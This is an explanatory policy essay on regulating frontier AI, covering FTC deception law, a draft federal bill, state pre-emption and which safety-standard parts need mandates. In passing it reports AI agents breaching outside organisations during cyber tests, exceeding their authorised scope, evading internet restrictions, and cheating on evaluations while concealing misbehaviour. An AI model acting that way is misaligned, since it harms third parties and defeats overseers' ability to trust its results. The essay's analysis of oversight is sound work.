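A developer's promise can have legal consequences even where no AI law applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

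The agency has used this power over technology companies since the mid-1990s, partly because Congress never passed a general privacy law. In 2020, for example, it accused Zoom of telling users that their meetings had end-to-end encryption when the company used a weaker method. Zoom settled and agreed to run a proper security programme.

The rule would apply to an AI developer that told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. The statement is specific and false, and a hospital or bank choosing between models might well rely on it. A promise to have "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, because the company can argue that its controls, however weak, fit the description.

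A developer that sincerely promises to hire an auditor by 31 December and misses the date hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. But if it leaves the promise on its website for months after abandoning the plan, it is misdescribing what it does now. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a statement in sales material than for a document that executives signed at the White House.

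The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can impose an order with rules for the company's future conduct. Breaking that order can lead to a large fine. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over violations of an order it had accepted in 2012. State attorneys general can usually bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, some of which allow fines for a first violation.

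Like SB 53, deception law holds a company only to what it has said. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a developer to promise less. Deception law also does not bind a holdout that never claimed to follow a standard.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to members of Congress. It would require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

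The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or its own escape from control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could block the model on its own.

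Under this procedure, the department could not have restricted Anthropic's models without going to court, as it did in June 2026. Hashim (2026) therefore argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic had spent nearly three weeks under those restrictions, so it has both a commercial motive for wanting a judge involved and direct experience of what can happen without one.

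Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important respects than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in the House that summer. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Bullock's view that Anthropic's draft gives the government almost no power to write further rules, while the FRONTIER Act gives it a great deal. A regulator with that power could presumably make a private testing standard compulsory later, whereas under Anthropic's draft Congress might have to pass another law.

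Bullock also said that one reason to prefer weaker powers is that a president who disliked an AI company could misuse an emergency shutdown or a broad power to make rules. He thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information and on employing auditors continuously instead of for occasional visits.

### Will federal law replace state law?

The dispute over Anthropic's draft was partly about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The draft would override state rules on public disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children and whistleblowers, and people harmed by AI could still sue under state law.

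Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that pre-emption should be narrow and produce a stronger and broader policy than individual states could achieve. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints his promise to clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

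Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on what states would have done next, because a weak federal standard could do more harm than none if it prevented stronger state ones. Anthropic's draft would bring independent evaluation to the whole country, whereas Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. But the October version would probably also have stopped California from requiring the independent testing that Newsom's experts recommended a month later.

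Congress has not overridden the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or pre-release tests, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam.

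Democrats have mostly resisted giving up state laws, while technology companies argue that different rules in each state cost too much to follow. Agreement is still possible. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

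## Which AI evaluation and safety standards would need a mandate?

Lawmakers who regulate frontier models, whether in Congress or the states, will have to decide which parts of a safety standard to make compulsory. Some rules in a standard for testing and releasing AI models benefit every developer when they all do the same thing, as with the choice of a stereo signal. Others are rules that each developer would like its competitors to follow, as with a limit on pollution.

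### Seven parts of a safety standard

A complete standard would cover how developers run tests, keep a model inside the test environment, and report the results. It would also set which results count as dangerous, what safeguards a developer must then add, and when the developer must stop releasing or training a model. Finally, it would specify who may audit the developer's work.

The ratings below are the author's judgements, based on the record in other industries and the evidence in the rest of this section.

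| Part of the standard | Do firms gain by matching one another? | Cost of complying | Can an outsider check it? | How fast does it date? | What can one holdout do? | Does it need a mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting results | Yes, once customers compare models | Low | Mostly | Slowly | Hide a bad result | For the duty to report, but not the format |
| Running tests | Partly | Moderate | Yes, with access to the model | Within months | Release a model that nobody has tested properly | For the duty to test, but not a named test |
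| Containing tests | Very little | Moderate | Only from inside the company | Over a few years | Harm outsiders directly | Yes |
| What counts as dangerous | Partly | Low to write, high to obey | Yes, if the wording is precise | Over a year or two | Choose a lax limit | Yes, but the wording isn't ready |
| Required safeguards | Very little | High | Partly, by attacking them | Within months | Supply the help that others refuse | Yes, for the result and not the method |
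| Stopping release or training | No | Very high | Release yes, training only from inside | Slowly | Make it costlier for others to stop | Yes |
| Who may audit | Yes, if customers trust the qualification | Low | Yes | Slowly | Hire a lenient auditor | Yes |

A mandate adds most where firms gain little by matching one another, compliance is expensive, and a single holdout can do a lot of damage. It works best where outsiders can check compliance and the wording will stay useful for years. Few parts of an AI safety standard meet both sets of conditions. For example, a rule on when to stop training has the strongest case for legal force, but outsiders can hardly check whether firms follow it. A common reporting format would be easy to enforce but probably needs little enforcement.

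### What developers and governments have agreed so far

Developers have done most of their joint work on evaluation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Forum.

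The Frontier Model Forum mostly describes what its members do rather than telling them what to do. It began with high-level advice in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024). *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) offers a "snapshot" of methods then in use. In August 2025 the Forum wrote that prescribed standards for outside assessments did not yet exist, which made assessors' results hard to compare. Its *Publications* list shows that it has since covered narrower subjects, such as testing in several languages and reporting incidents.

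The Frontier Model Forum's members have come closest to a common standard on hacking. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that their safety frameworks mostly share two warning signs: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself.

They agree much less on how to look for these signs. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that members had cited in reports on their models. Seven had only one user each, and none had more than three. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that the industry had no standard cyber test for a regulator to adopt in early 2026.

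Governments have published drafts, tools and test results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing a "zero draft" of a testing standard. In its request for comments, NIST said it plans to submit the finished draft to a private standards body as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard. The project page lists the draft only as an outline, and NIST expects the text to change again once a private body takes it up.

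Companies' comments show why this is slow. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) compares a general-purpose model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The X-ray program's makers can list in advance what to test because it has only one job, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models and wanted the draft to go to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, praised the draft for leaving companies free to design their own tests.

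Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, usually with the developer's cooperation, and in 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Shared software makes it easier for two laboratories to run the same test, but someone still has to decide which test they should run and what result should worry them.

### Reporting results

A score means little unless readers know how the tester got it. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that measures how efficiently a model learns without instructions. It shows how much the set-up can change a result, though it isn't a safety test. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two sets of scores for the same model on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% in one set and 99.9% in the other.

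The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses OpenAI-designed features that keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories instead of cutting them off. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness.

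OpenAI had already argued for the second approach. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that turning on two settings the company uses in its own products raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Testing with those settings is a reasonable way to measure what customers get, but the standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize now plans to report both results with clear labels.

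News outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW made the same mistake before pointing it out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Correcting the mistake didn't require a law, because ARC Prize had published both figures and has its own reasons to keep its scores comparable.

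Developers would still like to report the score that flatters their model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score near the top. On a safety test, developers have an incentive to score low, because a low score on hacking or biology lets them release a model with fewer restrictions. A weak harness would then make a dangerous model look safe. If a hacking test were as sensitive to the harness as ARC-AGI-3 was, a developer could cut its model's score by more than a third by limiting what the model remembered.

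Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its "time horizon". METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

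METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under the first scoring method and restricted under the other two.

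Developers could therefore help one another by agreeing to state the harness, the number of attempts and how they treat cheating. They hadn't done so consistently by 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports on chemical and biological tests with a published reporting standard. All three companies' reports had gaps, and each included useful details that the others left out.

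Outsiders can check some scores once a model is on sale. The Center for AI Safety reproduced a coding score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to repeat, because an evaluator often needs a version of the model without safeguards. Some details should also stay private. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* has experts review its cyber publications before release in case they would help attackers.

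A shared format for reporting evaluation results would probably spread without a mandate, as common stereo signals did once broadcasters expected others to use them. But a developer could still leave out a bad result, so reporting needs to be a legal duty. Developers could give sensitive details to regulators privately.

### Why a law should not name one test

OpenAI recommended one coding benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation later that year. The first benchmark it abandoned was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI helped create in 2024. Developers used it as a standard measure of coding ability, and three members of the Frontier Model Forum had cited it in connection with hacking.

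OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. First, engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct answers. Second, every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so the models had probably seen that material in training. Ten days earlier, the Forum's report on cyber risks had listed SWE-bench Verified among its members' benchmarks.

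OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and retracted its advice. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of tests that its own models take, but its first audit cast doubt on those models' successes as well as their failures. In the second audit, five engineers independently reviewed each task that an automated check had flagged.

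If a regulator had written OpenAI's February advice into law, the law would have required a test that its sponsor stopped recommending before the end of the year. Federal rules normally incorporate one dated edition of a standard, so correcting the mistake would have required another rule. Until then, developers would have had a legal reason to keep improving their scores on a faulty test.

Some kinds of test should last longer than others. A fixed set of published questions loses its value once models have trained on the answers or get nearly all of them right. A requirement to have skilled people attack a model for two weeks would stay useful, because the attackers can change their methods, but two teams won't make exactly the same attempts, so their results are harder to compare. Even if a test has to be replaced, the duty to test can stay the same for years.

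### Keeping tests contained

To find out whether a model can hack, evaluators give it hacking tools and something to attack. They may also remove safeguards that would make it refuse. If the test environment isn't properly sealed, the model may attack other people's computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

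None of these organisations had agreed to be a target. A customer can refuse to buy a model with a poor safety record, but a company that happens to be reachable from a badly configured test can't opt out or inspect the test beforehand.

Developers have some reason to prevent these breaches, which can bring lawsuits, investigations and embarrassment, but those risks existed before the incidents and didn't prevent them. A mandate could specify a result, as the American rule on electrode wires did. For example, it could require developers to ensure that no model under test can connect to a computer outside the test environment unless the computer's owner has agreed. Engineers could choose how to achieve that, and the rule wouldn't be tied to current security software.

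The main objection to sealed test environments is that they make some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A regulator could allow exceptions for those tests with closer monitoring. It would still need the power to inspect, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a test is well contained until containment fails.

### What counts as dangerous, and what follows

The Frontier Model Forum's members share two broad warning signs but define them differently. Amazon's cyber threshold covers a model that helps someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Meta has a threshold for a model that can automatically carry out every step of a break-in to a well-protected corporate network. A model that gave powerful help but still needed a skilled person at several steps might cross Amazon's threshold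 but not Meta's.

Several companies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled what "significant" means, so developers must use their own judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company treated all three of its new models as "High" in cyber and in biology and chemistry, and then chose the safeguards itself. OpenAI classified its models cautiously, but a company under more pressure to release could interpret its own wording more leniently.

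A common limit would let customers and regulators compare companies. Writing one takes little effort, but obeying it might be very expensive, so each company has a reason to argue for a limit just above what its next model can do. Current limits are also worded too vaguely for a court to enforce. A regulator could start by requiring companies to publish precise limits before they test, which would at least stop them from changing the limits after seeing the results.

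The same problem applies more strongly to safeguards. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users ask, or give the strongest hacking abilities only to vetted security workers. All of these annoy some legitimate customers, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. If five developers refuse a request, an attacker can go to a sixth that grants it. The five have then turned away customers and prevented little harm, unless their models were much more capable.

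A law that prescribed particular safeguards would become outdated. The Forum's report recommends no fixed combination of them, and notes that attackers can undo some safety training by training the model further. A regulator would do better to require a result, for example that skilled testers can't get serious help with an attack within a set time, and to make the test harder as attackers improve.

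### Promises to stop

The duty to pause development is the most burdensome one in a safety standard, and competitors gain the most when a firm complies with it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that unconditional promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

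A company with a long lead loses fairly little by pausing, because it can stop for a few months and remain ahead. Without a lead, it might lose customers and staff to a rival that keeps going, and the danger would arise anyway. Anthropic kept its promise to pause for when it has a long lead and dropped it for when it doesn't, as we would expect from the earlier arithmetic on safety standards. Nothing in American law prevented this, since even California lets developers weaken their published frameworks.

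Four months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, TechCentral reported. Dropping a promise and asking for a law can be consistent. Like the American lighter makers who wanted their own standard made compulsory, a developer might accept a duty to stop if its competitors had to stop too.

Companies do sometimes stop without a mandate, as they did later that year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September OpenAI stopped more work on its most capable models after an agent evaded internet restrictions during training, the Press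 Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These pauses had a commercial cost. OpenAI held back its new model while a competitor, Anthropic, was selling Claude Opus 5.5, which it had released on 22 September. Anthropic's changed policy does not show that unenforced commitments are worthless.

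But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons of its own to stop and fix the problem. Businesses won't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the company already faced investigations and possible lawsuits. The pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would handle a model that is reliable for paying customers but would help a stranger build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

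OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves how much to pause and when to resume. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't on sale but couldn't independently confirm which training had stopped. A mandate would require inspectors inside each company, or at least access to its computing records. It would also require clear conditions for lifting the order, or a temporary pause might become a ban because no official wanted to take responsibility for ending it.

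### Who may audit

Most of the seven parts depend on outsiders being able to check them, and outside evaluators currently usually work on the developer's terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

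METR also found that testing a finished model can't answer some important questions. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, it might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which was true.

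*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. These levels would let a customer see that two "audited" developers had undergone very different checks. The paper also argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are normal in older industries.

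Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show why the choice of evaluator matters. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Britain's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in a different test. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters for hacking requests) switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for Sol, as TNW reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests and conditions differed, so both results may be right, but a customer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had a much more favourable view of Astra.

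In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter calling for independent evaluators inside every frontier developer. To ensure independence, the letter says, developers should not own or govern the evaluators, give them other significant business, or pay them according to their findings. Evaluators should control what they publish and should disclose what access they had.

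Rules like these suit a mandate because a regulator can check ownership and payment terms from documents, the rules needn't change with each new model, and they cost little compared with the audit. However, qualified evaluators are scarce, so a strict rule could leave developers with nobody to hire. A regulator could phase the rules in, but should probably ban payment for favourable findings from the start.

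### One cyber evaluation under three rules

The same test can be optional, specifically required, or accepted as one way of meeting a broader duty. Suppose a developer is ready to release a new model. Evaluators would normally ask the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software, then see how far it gets in a simulated company network. The developer would rather skip this testing because a competitor is about to release a similar model.

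Under endorsement, the government recognises a private body's cyber test and promises simpler audits to developers that use it. Officials can recognise a better test as soon as one appears. A developer with an unusual model can use a method that suits it, and the government doesn't have to give a private body power over its competitors.

The hurried developer may still skip the test, because simpler audits are probably worth less to it than being first to market. In the earlier comparison, this means the advantage *e* is smaller than the cost of complying. Endorsement might work if large customers or insurers also required the test, but they care mainly about attacks on themselves and may not ask whether the model would help someone attack a hospital.

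A mandate to follow a named test offers more than an endorsement does. If, in July 2026, Congress required every frontier model to take ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, and restricted any model that scored 90% or more, every developer would face the same rule, and a regulator could repeat the test to catch a false report.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, so the law would have left it unrestricted, even though OpenAI had put it in the "High" category for cyber. Astra scored 100% when OpenAI released it in September, about eight weeks after the company published Sol's system card. The law would have restricted Astra, but any stronger model would also score 100%, so the test could no longer measure how much more dangerous that model was.

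Congress might instead have picked ExploitGym, another hacking test. Astra scored only 42.4% on it, according to Willison, who writes about AI on his blog, so the same 90% limit would have left Astra unrestricted too. The outcome would have depended on which test lawmakers chose, and developers would have had good reason to lobby for the harder one.

**A mandate to evaluate, with an updatable method.** The law would require each frontier developer to measure its model's hacking ability before release, using a strong harness and a sealed environment, and to give the results to a public agency. A separate standard would describe the current tests, and a private body would revise it, though the agency could reject a bad revision. The EU's arrangement is broadly similar, with duties in the AI Act and much of the method in a voluntary code.

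This stops the hurried developer from skipping the evaluation but still lets the test change. A revised American infant-product standard normally becomes compulsory after 180 days, which would be too slow for AI because ExploitBench went from useful to saturated in less time. An AI standard could name several tests, each to be replaced automatically once a model scores above, say, 80%. The agency would approve the replacement tests in advance, so it wouldn't have to review each change in a hurry.

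The main objection to this option is that a private body funded by developers may choose lenient tests, and the agency would need scarce and expensive experts to notice. A flexible duty is also harder to enforce than a fixed one, because a developer accused of using a weak harness could argue for months about what "strong" meant while its model stayed on sale.

| | Endorse the test | Mandate the named test | Mandate evaluation, with an updatable method |
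|---|---|---|---|
| Can the hurried developer skip it? | Yes | No | No |
| How quickly can the test change? | As soon as officials recognise a new one | When lawmakers or regulators amend the rule | Within weeks, if the agency has approved replacements |
| Main weakness | A holdout releases an untested model | The test soon stops measuring danger | Developers may influence the method |

The third option is probably the best for cyber evaluations, because the weaknesses of the other two are harder to fix. Congress can't make a mandatory test stay useful for longer, and an endorsement has no effect on a developer that doesn't want it. But Congress can pay for expert staff and prevent developers from funding the people who write the tests. It could also require a developer to wait for the agency's response before releasing a model, so that a dispute about the harness would delay the release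 instead of leaving the model on sale.

The evaluation would still only produce information. A developer that found its model could attack a power grid would meet its duty by reporting the result, unless the law also limited which models it could release.
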